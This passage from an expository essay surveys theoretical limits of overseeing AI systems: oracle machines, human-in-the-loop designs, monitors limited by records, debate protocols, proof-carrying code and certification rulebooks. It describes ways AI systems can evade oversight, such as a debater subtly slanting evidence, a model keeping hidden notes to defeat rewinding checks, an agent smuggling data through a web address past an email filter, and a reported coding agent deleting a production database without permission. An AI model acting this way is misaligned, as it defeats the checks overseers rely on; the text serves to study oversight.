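A person who reviews the cases a guard gets wrong supplies answers from outside the computation. Many of the proofs so far rule out only computable methods, so they might not apply to an overseer who can consult an outside source. Whether the source helps depends on what the overseer lacks, which may be computing power or information.

### Oracle machines

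Turing's 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* introduced a mathematical model of outside help, in which a machine has access to "a kind of oracle" that correctly answers one type of question. Turing said nothing about how the oracle works, except that it "cannot be a machine". The machine consulting it follows a table of rules except in one special state, where the oracle answers the question written on the tape. The machine then moves to one of two other states, depending on whether the answer is yes or no.

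Turing's oracle can determine whether any ordinary machine prints infinitely many digits. It can therefore also determine whether a program halts, because one can write a machine that simulates the program and prints digits for ever if the simulation ends. An oracle that answers only halting questions is weaker but still very useful. With its help, a gatekeeper could judge the program that opens a safe if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The gatekeeper would write a version that stops instead of opening the safe, and ask the oracle whether that version ever stops. (Identifying every total program from its outputs takes a somewhat weaker oracle, as Adleman and Blum proved.)

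A program that can consult the oracle cannot solve the halting problem for programs that can consult it too. The original halting proof still works. Suppose a program D with access to the oracle could always determine whether any program with the same access halts. A program q, also with access, could then run D on q's own text and do the opposite of what D predicts, so D's prediction about q would be wrong.

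Turing noted that his 1936 argument applied directly to machines with the stronger oracle he had defined. A more powerful oracle could be used to predict the behaviour of every program that consults the first one, but not of every program that consults the more powerful oracle itself. The same limit applies to each more powerful oracle after that.

A halting oracle is still logically consistent, because it has to be right only about ordinary programs, and q isn't one. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, illustrate this with an imaginary machine that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, and so on. After one second it has completed infinitely many steps, so it can simulate any ordinary program and leave a mark if the program stops. This machine is logically possible, but a larger system that can use the mark in further calculations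 can't solve the halting problem for systems of its own kind.

An overseer with a halting oracle would have a decisive advantage over an ordinary program, but would lose it if the program gained access to the same oracle.

### Why a human is not a halting oracle

A halting oracle is right about every program, however long, and answers at once. Nobody has shown that people can do this. Contributors to the Busy Beaver proof had to work out one at a time whether each of the last thirteen machines halts, and nobody yet knows whether a machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will halt.

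Turing's 1939 paper gives human intuition a role. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Turing started with a consistent set of axioms and added the statement that they are consistent as a new axiom. This gives a stronger set, and the step can be repeated. If the process continues in a suitable way, even beyond infinitely many steps, any true statement of the form "this program never stops" becomes provable at some stage. But no mechanical test can always recognise which ways of continuing are valid, and Turing called the ability to recognise them "intuition".

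*Alan Turing*, an article about Turing's work, mentions a possible interpretation that links the oracle to human intuition, but notes that the oracle can also be simply a mathematical tool. The theorems hold under either interpretation, and they don't show that any person has reliable intuition about arbitrary programs.

Consulting more AI systems doesn't provide a halting oracle either. Li and colleagues observe that a single program can simulate any collection of computable checkers and the computable procedure that coordinates them. The halting proof therefore applies to the whole collection.

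### Three ways to involve a person

The oracle machine is still a useful model of human oversight if the oracle can be wrong. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the automated part of a system as the machine and the person's answers as the oracle's. These answers may be mistaken or inconsistent. Radiologists, for example, judge prostate scans more pessimistically later in the day. The designer knows the possible questions but has to make the system work with whatever answers people give.

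Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-or-continue monitoring | Stop the process, but not otherwise change the result | Offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| One decision at the end | Give one answer, which becomes the result | Offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one |
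| Repeated interaction | Give answers that affect later steps and later questions | Starts from "I want to visit my sibling", asks about times, luggage and passengers, and may suggest a train or another day |

A question counts only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. A system that asks many questions but doesn't use the answers is still a stop-or-continue monitor.

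Even with a perfect reviewer, what a system can compute depends on whether it can process the reviewer's answer before giving its own. Suppose the reviewer always knows whether a program halts, and the system has to determine whether a program runs for ever. If the system can process the answer, it only has to swap yes and no. If it must give the reviewer's answer as its own, it would first have to translate every program that runs for ever into one that halts, and every program that halts into one that runs for ever. Anyone could then confirm that a program never halts by running its translation until it halted. No system can do this translation, because no procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that never halts.

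Chiodo and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction allows a system to solve the most problems with a given person's help. But the theory doesn't measure how much work the person has to do. Suppose the route planner needs answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. If the questions are fixed in advance, the planner could instead work out a route for every combination of answers and let the driver choose from a list of 1,048,576 options. Both methods can produce the same routes, but answering 20 questions takes a few minutes, while reading the list at ten seconds per option would take about four months without a break.

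### How human oversight fails

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five types, drawing on consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups and on earlier research. The fault may lie in the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, or outside circumstances such as laws and workplace pressure.

They find all five in a fatal crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it had no category for a pedestrian outside a crossing. It spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down, allegedly at a phone.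 The driver, not the company, was then held legally liable.

Although the driver could formally stop the car at any moment, the warning came too late for a driver who wasn't already watching the road. Calling the crash "human error" would hide the decisions that made the error likely, such as expecting someone to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do.

Repeated interaction gives a person more influence, but Chiodo and colleagues argue that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, which makes the process easier to explain. But each answer also affects later questions and answers, so after a harmful result it may be impossible to say which step caused it. If the person instead makes a single decision at the end, their contribution is clear, but most of the process stays hidden.

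They argue that this trade-off is unavoidable but do not prove it as a theorem. An investigator could sometimes reduce the trade-off by replaying a deterministic machine with one answer changed. The replay would show how the machine's next step depended on that answer, but not how the person would have answered any new questions that followed.

Chiodo and colleagues use the same analysis to criticise Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The word "effectively" suggests that the power to stop a system isn't enough, but they object that the law doesn't specify which arrangement would be. Oversight is also meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but someone who sees only a finished credit score can hardly tell whether the system violated the applicant's rights in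 producing it.

A European court case shows how a person's final decision can become a formality. The German company SCHUFA calculated credit scores that banks used to decide whom to lend to. The banks relied on the scores so heavily that in 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as an automated decision under data protection law. Chiodo and colleagues want regulators to recommend repeated interaction in such cases. That would give reviewers more chances to notice a problem, but also to get tired or introduce mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

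### When the record does not contain the answer

A halting oracle supplies missing computation. It is no help to an overseer who lacks information, a difference that Hamlen and colleagues had already drawn for monitors. Li and colleagues give a simple theorem about the second problem. They consider a monitor that reads a system's complete internal record, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs, and must determine whether the system kept to its goal:

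*If two possible runs leave the same record, but the system kept to its goal in only one of them, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both runs correctly.*

The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. The proof doesn't assume that the monitor is computable, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help. A second monitor that reads the same record wouldn't help either. Tossing a coin can make the verdicts differ, but can't make both reliably correct.

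An invented citation is a clear example. Suppose an AI system writes a paper with a reference that lists authors, a title, a journal and a year. The text is the same whether or not the cited work exists, so nobody can tell from the paper alone, but a search of the literature can show which is true. Li and colleagues report that in early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that doesn't exist.

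In another of their examples, a coding agent has to update a particular service but can reach it only through an alias. If the alias points to a different service whose responses look the same as the intended one's, the agent's record can't reveal the mistake, but authenticated information about the target's identity would.

The theorem also has a positive counterpart. The record and the extra information together determine the correct verdict if and only if the system kept to its goal in all possible runs that share both, or in none of them. Even then, computing the verdict may be impossible in general, as it is for the halting problem, where no information is missing.

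Whether two such runs exist has to be shown for each system. If the goal is a proof that a proof checker accepts, the record is enough. Li and colleagues also conclude that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement" for AI that serves people. The theorem alone doesn't imply this, because the missing information could come from a database or a sensor. Their conclusion depends on a separate claim that only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise such a system's goals.

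### How far apart checks can be

If outside checks are necessary, a designer has to decide how often to make them. Li and colleagues divide a long task into steps, such as one round in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least p, given that all the steps before it were correct. A stretch of L steps is then entirely correct with probability at least p^L. If the designer wants this guarantee to reach a target τ before any outside correction, the longest permitted stretch is

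L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the formula gives 13.5, so checks may be at most 13 steps apart. The probability that all the steps are correct is at least 0.513 for 13 steps, but this lower bound falls to 0.488 for 14. Making the steps more reliable, with p = 0.99, raises the limit to 68 steps, while keeping p = 0.95 and setting a stricter target of τ = 0.9 lowers it to 2.

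Now take a task of 100 steps, and suppose that each check finds and repairs an error with probability at least 0.99 and never spoils correct work. Li and colleagues compare two schedules:

- **A check every 13 steps.** This takes eight checks, including one at the end. A stretch contains an error with probability at most 0.487, and the check then fails with probability at most 0.01, so the risk per stretch is at most 0.487%. The risk that at least one of the eight checks fails is at most 1 − (1 − 0.00487)^8, or 3.83%.
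- **One check at the end.** The guarantee that all 100 steps are correct is only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so in the worst case the check almost certainly has an error to repair. It fails with probability at most 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.994%.

The single check looks better because it can fail only once. The calculation assumes that a check can repair 100 steps of work as reliably as 13, however many errors have built up. On that assumption, adding checks always makes the bound worse, and a check after every step would give a bound of 4.88%.

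The two percentages also measure different things. The 3.83% includes cases in which an early check fails but a later one corrects the resulting error, while the 0.994% covers only errors that remain at the end. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the bounds can't show which schedule works better.

Irreversible actions are the main reason not to leave checking until the end. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database without permission, during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code. The formula for L* treats such an action the same as a spelling mistake. Li and colleagues count a repair as successful only if it leaves no forbidden irreversible effect, so a final check on this kind of task could not be 99% reliable. If its reliability fell below about 96%, the bound for the final check would exceed 3.83%. Li and colleagues recommend checking before every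 serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the schedule. The model also leaves out the resources each check uses and the work wasted when an early error goes unnoticed.

### Human judgement in AI debate

Even well-timed checks help little if the reviewer can't understand the work. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. The models do most of the searching for errors, so the judge may need to look at only a small part of the argument.

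Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Suppose the debaters disagree about a calculation with 2^20 (about a million) elementary operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one it claims is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find the location, then the disputed result and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total. This works if the debater who is right plays well enough to find the error or defend the calculation.

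Many tasks also depend on human judgements that no one can reduce to elementary operations. Researchers model these as an oracle and try to limit how many questions the judge has to answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. If a debater lists two thirds of the papers as support for a false claim, at least a quarter of the list must be wrong, so a few random checks will probably expose the lie. If the debater lists 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong paper changes the outcome, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

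Their protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile. It guarantees that honest play wins with high probability on each question, whereas the earlier protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) guaranteed this only on average over many questions. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement purely as an oracle can work with substantially fewer questions.

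Fragile arguments are also hard to check when there is only one AI model and no opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe an impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan in *How to Avoid Debate*. If an oracle's answers are random and the result depends on every one of them, the checker has to verify them all, so no efficient method can check every computation that uses an oracle.

Random checks can test a result that would stay the same if a small fraction of the answers changed. If that fraction is 1%, a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be false. In that case, 300 random checks will find at least one false answer with a probability of over 95%, whether there are ten thousand answers or a billion.

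These checks work only if the model can't adjust its answer to one question based on the others. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so that it has no memory of the others. In their experiment, the oracle was an image classifier rather than a person. The checker consulted it about 76 times, while the largest calculation would have needed 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

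### Answers that vary at random

People may answer the same question differently on different occasions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a 2024 debate protocol in which the oracle answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. The first debater states the probability of each step in a computation, and the second can object to any estimate. The judge settles an objection by asking the oracle the same question many times. An honest first debater wins with probability at least 2/3 if the claim under debate is true and small errors in the step probabilities can't change the final probability much.

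This theorem shows what is possible, but it isn't a practical plan for human judges. With the constants in the proof, settling one objection about a human judgement takes almost 20 million answers, even in the easiest case the theorem covers. A tighter analysis might reduce that number. Another problem is that repeated answers from real people aren't independent, because people remember what they said before, and several people may share the same misconception, which repetition won't average out.

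Holland and colleagues also prove that a debater can influence what the judge learns without affecting the verdict. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and one debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can choose true evidence that suggests this. In the formal version, the debater shifts every stated probability slightly, depending on a hidden fact. Each shift is too small for a successful objection, but the information revealed by the shifts accumulates over the rounds.

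As a partial remedy, the opponent can challenge the average error over a longer series of rounds, where random errors tend to cancel out but a constant shift doesn't. An honest debater still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5, while a debater who uses a large enough constant shift wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge has to do more work, and other ways of slanting the evidence remain possible.

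These proofs define correctness by the human answers, so none of them can reveal a mistaken human judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead treats the person as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Both rates have to be measured or bounded for each application.

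### When outside input helps

Outside input helps an overseer when it is correct, arrives while someone can still act on it, can't be shaped by the system under review, and carries information that the record lacks. If the record is complete but the overseer can't compute the answer from it, the input must instead supply that answer.

Correct input can still be too vague or too late. Chiodo and colleagues also analyse the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019, when the alarm system sent the message "fire" to the monitoring office without the exact location. A guard had to confirm the fire in person but climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Staff called the fire brigade more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

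With AI systems, an overseer also has to check where the input comes from. If a reviewer doubts a citation and asks the system that wrote it to search for the paper, the system could invent the search results as well, so the reviewer needs to search the library catalogue directly. A system that learns the reviewer's verdict before it acts may also be able to make the verdict wrong, as the robots described earlier do.

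## Certifying a program before it runs

A gatekeeper can also get help from the programmer, who may know why the program is safe. If the programmer supplies a proof, the gatekeeper doesn't have to trust the programmer, because a machine can check the proof line by line.

### Proofs that come with the code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, called this arrangement *proof-carrying code*. They wanted to let users run their own code inside an operating system's kernel, the central part that controls the whole machine. Code runs fast there, but one stray write can corrupt everything else. Their method has four steps:

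1. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, which defines the permitted actions and states what the code can take for granted when it starts.
2. A fixed procedure works backwards through the code, from the last instruction to the first. It builds a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that no instruction breaks the policy.
3. The programmer proves this statement and attaches the proof to the code.
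4. The kernel checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the right statement for this code. If so, the code runs without any further checks.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry made up of a tag and a data word. A user's code may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. Suppose some code reads the tag, then writes to the data word only if the tag is not 0. The statement to prove is then "the tag is readable and, if the tag is not 0, the data word is writable", which follows directly from the policy. If the programmer forgets to test the tag, the statement becomes "the tag is readable and the data word is writable". The policy doesn't imply this, so no valid proof exists.

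Tampering with the code changes the statement to be proved, so the old proof is usually no longer valid. If it is still valid, the altered code also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, short programs that pick out the network messages an application wants. Each filter's proof was checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than filters protected by other methods because they needed no checks while running. A program generated all the proofs for these filters, which contained no loops. In general, though, finding such proofs is "not completely automatable", and Necula and Lee named this as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. A programmer who can't find a proof can make the proof easier by adding a run-time check to the code, but this slows the program.

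The Linux kernel accepts small programs in a format called eBPF and checks their safety itself, without requiring a proof. Its documentation, *eBPF verifier*, describes two steps. The first rejects any program that contains a loop or an instruction that can never run. The second follows every possible path through the program and tracks the kind of value each register (a small storage slot in the processor) holds. For example, the verifier treats a copy of a valid memory address as a valid address, but it treats the sum of an address and itself as an ordinary number because the sum no longer points to anything meaningful.

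A program without loops has finitely many paths, so the check always finishes. But each branch can double the number of paths, so 20 branches can produce about a million. So the kernel also limits the length of the analysis, and it may reject a short, harmless program because checking it would take too long.

Proof-carrying code and the eBPF verifier are both designed to be sound, and both reject some safe programs. In November 2026, Pérez-Acle proved that any system that admits programs based on checkable evidence must reject some safe ones, and identified which kinds of rule cause the problem.

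### Evidence for three rules

Pérez-Acle calls a piece of finite evidence about a program a *certificate*. A *rulebook* comes with a total program, the *verifier*, that accepts or rejects any proposed certificate for any program. The rulebook covers a program if the verifier accepts at least one certificate for that program. In proof-carrying code, the certificates are proofs. A certificate that a program opens a safe can be the number of steps the program takes to open it.

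The sets of programs that rulebooks of this kind cover are exactly the confirmable sets. If a rulebook covers a program, anyone can confirm this by trying possible certificates one by one until one passes. Conversely, if a procedure confirms membership of a set, the number of steps it takes to output yes for a program can serve as that program's certificate.

A gatekeeper might have two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. If both were complete and made no mistakes, searching them at the same time would settle every case, and the rule would be decidable. Pérez-Acle examines whether either rulebook can be complete for three rules:

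- **Safety:** the program never opens the safe.
- **Secrecy:** the program receives a secret bit, and what it publishes is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. Only the published values and their order count, not their timing.
- **Response:** the program eventually answers every input.

As shown earlier, violations of the safety rule are confirmable and compliance is not. For the other two rules, neither side is confirmable. The proof uses four programs, each of which simulates a machine M on some fixed input:

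| What one wants to confirm | Program | If M never halts | If M halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the secrecy rule | Simulates M, then publishes the secret bit | Publishes nothing for either secret, so it complies | Publishes the secret, so it breaks the rule |
| Violation of the secrecy rule | If the secret is 0, publishes 0 at once. If it is 1, simulates M first and then publishes 0 | Publishes 0 for one secret and nothing for the other, so it breaks the rule | Publishes 0 for both secrets, so it complies |
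| Compliance with the response rule | On input n, simulates M for n steps. Loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise answers 0 | Answers every input, so it complies | Leaves all large enough inputs unanswered, so it breaks the rule |
| Violation of the response rule | Simulates M, then answers 0 | Answers nothing, so it breaks the rule | Answers every input, so it complies |

In every row, the program has the property to be confirmed if and only if M never halts. A procedure that could confirm the property for every program that has it could therefore confirm, for every machine that never halts, that it never halts, which is impossible.

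Some breaches of the secrecy rule are still easy to confirm. If a program publishes 0 first for one secret and 1 first for the other, two short runs are enough to show the breach. Confirming a breach is difficult when one run has published something and the other hasn't yet, because the second run may just be slow.

An oracle for the halting problem can settle the safety rule with one question per program, but it can't settle the other two rules. Checking that a program answers every input would take a separate question for each input, and Pérez-Acle proves that this can't be avoided. A stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that can consult the first one, settles all three rules. For the response rule, one writes a program that uses the first oracle to search for an unanswered input, then asks the stronger oracle whether the search ever ends.

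### What a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle also gives a general test for whether evidence can confirm a rule. The test uses a finite record of visible behaviour, such as "on input 0 it publishes 5 and then opens the safe, and on input 3 it returns 7". A program *matches* the record if, on each recorded input, its visible behaviour begins with the recorded actions. It may do anything afterwards or on other inputs.

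*For a rule about visible behaviour, the programs on one side form a confirmable set exactly when a computer can list finite records such that a program is on that side if and only if it matches at least one of them.*

If such a list exists, one can confirm that a program is on that side by running it on the inputs in each record until it matches a record. The proof of the converse extends the Rice–Shapiro theorem from returned values to visible actions. In the earlier proof, a program r ran two programs p and q side by side and returned whichever answer came first. With actions, r might perform the same action twice and couldn't undo it. Instead, r performs p's actions until the simulated machine halts, then runs q from the start and performs only the actions it hasn't already performed. This works because q performs all of p's actions, in the same order, before any others.

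The silent program from the proof of Rice's theorem never does anything visible, so under this test it matches only the empty record. Every program matches that record, so any list that covers the silent program covers all programs. If a behavioural rule permits some programs and forbids others, the side that contains the silent program is therefore never confirmable, however the rule is worded. The silent program obeys the safety and secrecy rules, so nobody can confirm compliance with them in general. It breaks the response rule, so nobody can confirm violations of that rule in general.

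The other side may or may not be confirmable. A program breaks the safety rule if it matches any record in which it opens the safe. Complying with the response rule takes infinitely many answers, which no finite record can contain. Violations of the secrecy rule fail the test for a different reason. A program that publishes 1 only when the secret is 0 breaks the rule, but it complies if it is changed to publish 1 for the other secret too. The changed program matches every record that the original matches, so no list can include the original and exclude the changed program.

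Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to base compliance on something the program visibly does, such as "calls the audit procedure on input 0". A single run can confirm this, and nothing the program does later can undo it. But such a rule can't replace a prohibition, because a program can call the audit procedure and then open the safe. If the rule required the call on every input, compliance would again be impossible to confirm.

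### A safe program that the rulebook misses

Any sound rulebook for safe programs leaves out infinitely many of them, by the same argument as for a language model that writes only permitted texts. Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a missing program from the rulebook. The program, q, does the following:

1. It obtains its own text, by the same method as other self-reproducing programs.
2. It goes through all possible certificates and runs the rulebook's verifier on each, to find one that certifies q as safe.
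3. If it finds one, it opens the safe.

If a valid certificate for q existed, q would find it and open the safe, so the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. A sound rulebook never does this, so no such certificate exists. q therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify.

Since q consists of the verifier and a fixed amount of extra code, every sound rulebook with a verifier of n bits fails to certify some safe program of n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple sound rulebooks, with verifiers between 64 and 409 characters long. The extra code took 938 to 949 characters. None of the rulebooks certified its own q, and no q opened the safe in 100,000 steps. One of the rulebooks covers only programs whose text doesn't contain the instruction to open the safe, so it fails to certify its q simply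 because q contains that instruction.

A similar program works for the response rule. On input n, it checks the first n certificates, loops forever if one of them certifies that it answers every input, and otherwise answers 0. (Pérez-Acle's version searches without a limit, which would prevent it from ever answering, but stopping after n certificates repairs the proof.)

Adding q to the rulebook creates a new rulebook that misses a new q. In practice, a gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing q, because q never does anything. A useful program could contain the same search, but its programmer could remove it. The construction therefore proves that no sound rulebook is complete, but it does not show that any rulebook must block work that people want done.

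### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Anyone who knows that a rulebook is sound can prove that its q is safe, even though the rulebook can't certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use this gap to derive a theorem about AI systems that check programs. They published it at a conference on responsible computing, FORC, in 2026. The theorem uses three definitions:

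- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system is *human-level* if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. Suppose that A checks whether programs halt on every input, and that A itself always halts. A program G can run A on G's own text, loop forever if A answers "always halts", and halt otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't answer "always halts", so G halts. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G always halts, but A can't give that answer.

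If A may run forever, G can't wait for its answer, so in this version G receives a program P and a supposed record of A checking P. If the record is genuine and ends with "always halts", G runs P on the same two inputs. Otherwise, G stops. Checking a finite record always finishes, and an accurate A approves only programs that always halt, so G always halts. If A ever approved G, someone could give G its own text and the record of that approval. G would then run a copy of itself on the same inputs, that copy would run another, and so on forever, so A's approval would have been wrong.

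The theorem also covers a system that checks whether programs enter specified harmful states, provided that it always halts and doesn't enter those states itself. The theorem holds even if some error is acceptable. Suppose that the system's answers are randomized, and that whenever it has a nonzero chance of answering "halts", that chance is within 0.25 of the program's true probability of halting, with the corresponding condition for "does not halt". If the system always halts, it must still answer "don't know" about some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

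The definition of "human-level" is very demanding, since a single specially constructed program is enough to disqualify a system. The people in the proof can do what A can't only because they assume that A is accurate, and their proof fails if that assumption is false. A second system with the same assumption could also prove that G halts, though it would fail on a new G built from its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this and say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior to AI. People may therefore have good grounds to admit a program that a gatekeeper can't certify from its own evidence.

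### Admitting what must be admitted

A gatekeeper doesn't have to admit every safe program to be useful. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that it *must* admit from those that it merely *may* admit, and proves the following:

*A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can admit everything it must and nothing forbidden exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must admit and no forbidden one. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough.*

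This holds because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and a procedure that decides or confirms membership in such a set can serve as the gatekeeper.

Suppose the gatekeeper must admit every program with exactly two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. The gatekeeper can identify these programs by checking their text, and all of them obey the safety, secrecy and response rules. It can therefore do its job perfectly, even though all three rules are undecidable. The eBPF verifier uses a decidable set in the same way. With proof-carrying code, the programs that have a valid proof form a confirmable set, and the programmer must search for the proof, which may take forever. The kernel never has to wait, because it can refuse any program that arrives without a proof.

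The theorem doesn't help if the gatekeeper must admit *every* safe program, because no confirmable set contains all the safe programs and nothing else. Letting the gatekeeper reject some safe programs doesn't always help either. Suppose users label each program "urgent" or "optional", and the gatekeeper must admit every safe program labelled "urgent". A confirmable set that met this requirement could be used to confirm safety in general, since anyone could label a program "urgent" and submit it.

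A gatekeeper that must never admit a forbidden program gains nothing from randomness. A computer can try every finite sequence of coin tosses and confirm each program that the random gatekeeper has any chance of admitting. A gatekeeper without randomness could therefore admit exactly those programs.

How many safe programs a simple set leaves out depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for finite models, tiny machines that a computer can classify exactly. Of the 2,744 models with three states, 1,850 are safe, meaning they never perform the forbidden action. The simplest sound test admits a model only if none of its states performs that action, and it admitted 71.9% of the 1,850. Among the 5,153,632 models with five states, it admitted 47.3% of the safe ones. The test rejects safe models that have the forbidden action in a state they never reach, and larger models can have more such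 states.

The simplest test for the secrecy rule, "publishes nothing anywhere", did worse, and the share of permitted models it accepted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. For the response rule, a test that refuses every model with a loop accepted exactly the permitted models.

The losses in this experiment come from crude tests, since an exact test exists for every finite model, and better tests can lose much less. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small programming language. Methods that classify a program only on firm evidence classified 98.2% of them for the safety rule, without error. For the secrecy rule, they classified only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known.

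### When an admitted program changes

A certificate applies only to the text the gatekeeper checked. If an admitted program rewrites itself, the new version needs a new certificate. Gumbau Mezquita proved in 2026 that for some methods of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next change will alter its status as safe or unsafe.

The certificate could be renewed at each change by a gatekeeper that accepts only updates with a proof, as suggested earlier, and keeps the old version in service until it has checked the proof. Gumbau Mezquita objects that no general method can renew the certificate before a change, and that renewing it afterwards leaves a period in which an uncertified version is already running. The gatekeeper avoids that period and doesn't need a general method, but it will refuse some safe updates. The arrangement also works only if the program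 can't replace its own running code without going through the gatekeeper.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues against having one AI system supervise another. To check a fully general system, the supervisor would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. This assumes that each supervisor has to work out for itself whether the system below it is safe. If the system has to supply a proof that it meets a safety policy, the supervisor can be much simpler than the system. Necula and Lee describe their proof checker as very simple, and it works for any program that comes with a valid proof. The chain of supervisors can then end with a proof checker small enough for people to examine, though they still have to make sure that the policy is the right one.

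### Restricting what programs can do

Instead of certifying each program, designers can build a system in which no program can act on the outside world directly. *The Two Boundaries*, whose author works at the company Mashin, proposes this for AI agents. Programs can compute anything, but to take an action, such as sending an email, they must send a request to a single checkpoint, which either performs the action or refuses it. Operating systems already handle ordinary programs' requests to open files similarly.

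The checkpoint is a monitor, so it has to evaluate only the current request, for instance by checking that the program has the necessary permission. Designers must prove in advance that no program can get around the checkpoint, but they have to do this only once for the whole system.

The paper gives the example of an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive data, but the agent puts the data into a web address and visits that address instead. If emails and web requests went through a single checkpoint, the agent would need permission for the web request too, but this alone wouldn't show whether a particular address contained disguised data. A checkpoint that allows only a fixed list of addresses can reliably block disguised data, but it also blocks harmless addresses. A checkpoint that has to recognise disguised data has the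 same difficulty as the filters described earlier. The paper notes that such a system will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The main practical obstacle in 1996 was the work of finding proofs, which AI models have since greatly reduced. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. By comparison, verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. The new proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

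The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test starts the library from a specific entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these entry points and all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally on every one of these inputs, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

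Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it patched the library before proving it safe. An engineer working with a chosen program can change it if they can't prove it safe, whereas a gatekeeper for arbitrary programs has to judge each one as written.

As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proofs, because a machine can check them. The results hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a real machine that differs from the model could still fail. They also don't show that the libraries do their jobs correctly, since a program can exit normally on every input and still return a wrong answer or publish a secret.

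## Time limits, finite machines and finite tests

The proofs for the 123 libraries cover inputs up to a fixed size, and every real computer has limited time and memory. Every question about a finite machine is decidable, so the impossibility theorems do not directly apply to real computers. But answering a decidable question may take far too long to be useful, and for some questions no method can avoid this.

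### A budget of T steps

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time-hierarchy theorem*. Roughly, for any reasonable time limit, there is a yes-or-no problem that no program can solve within the limit but that some program can solve in somewhat more time.

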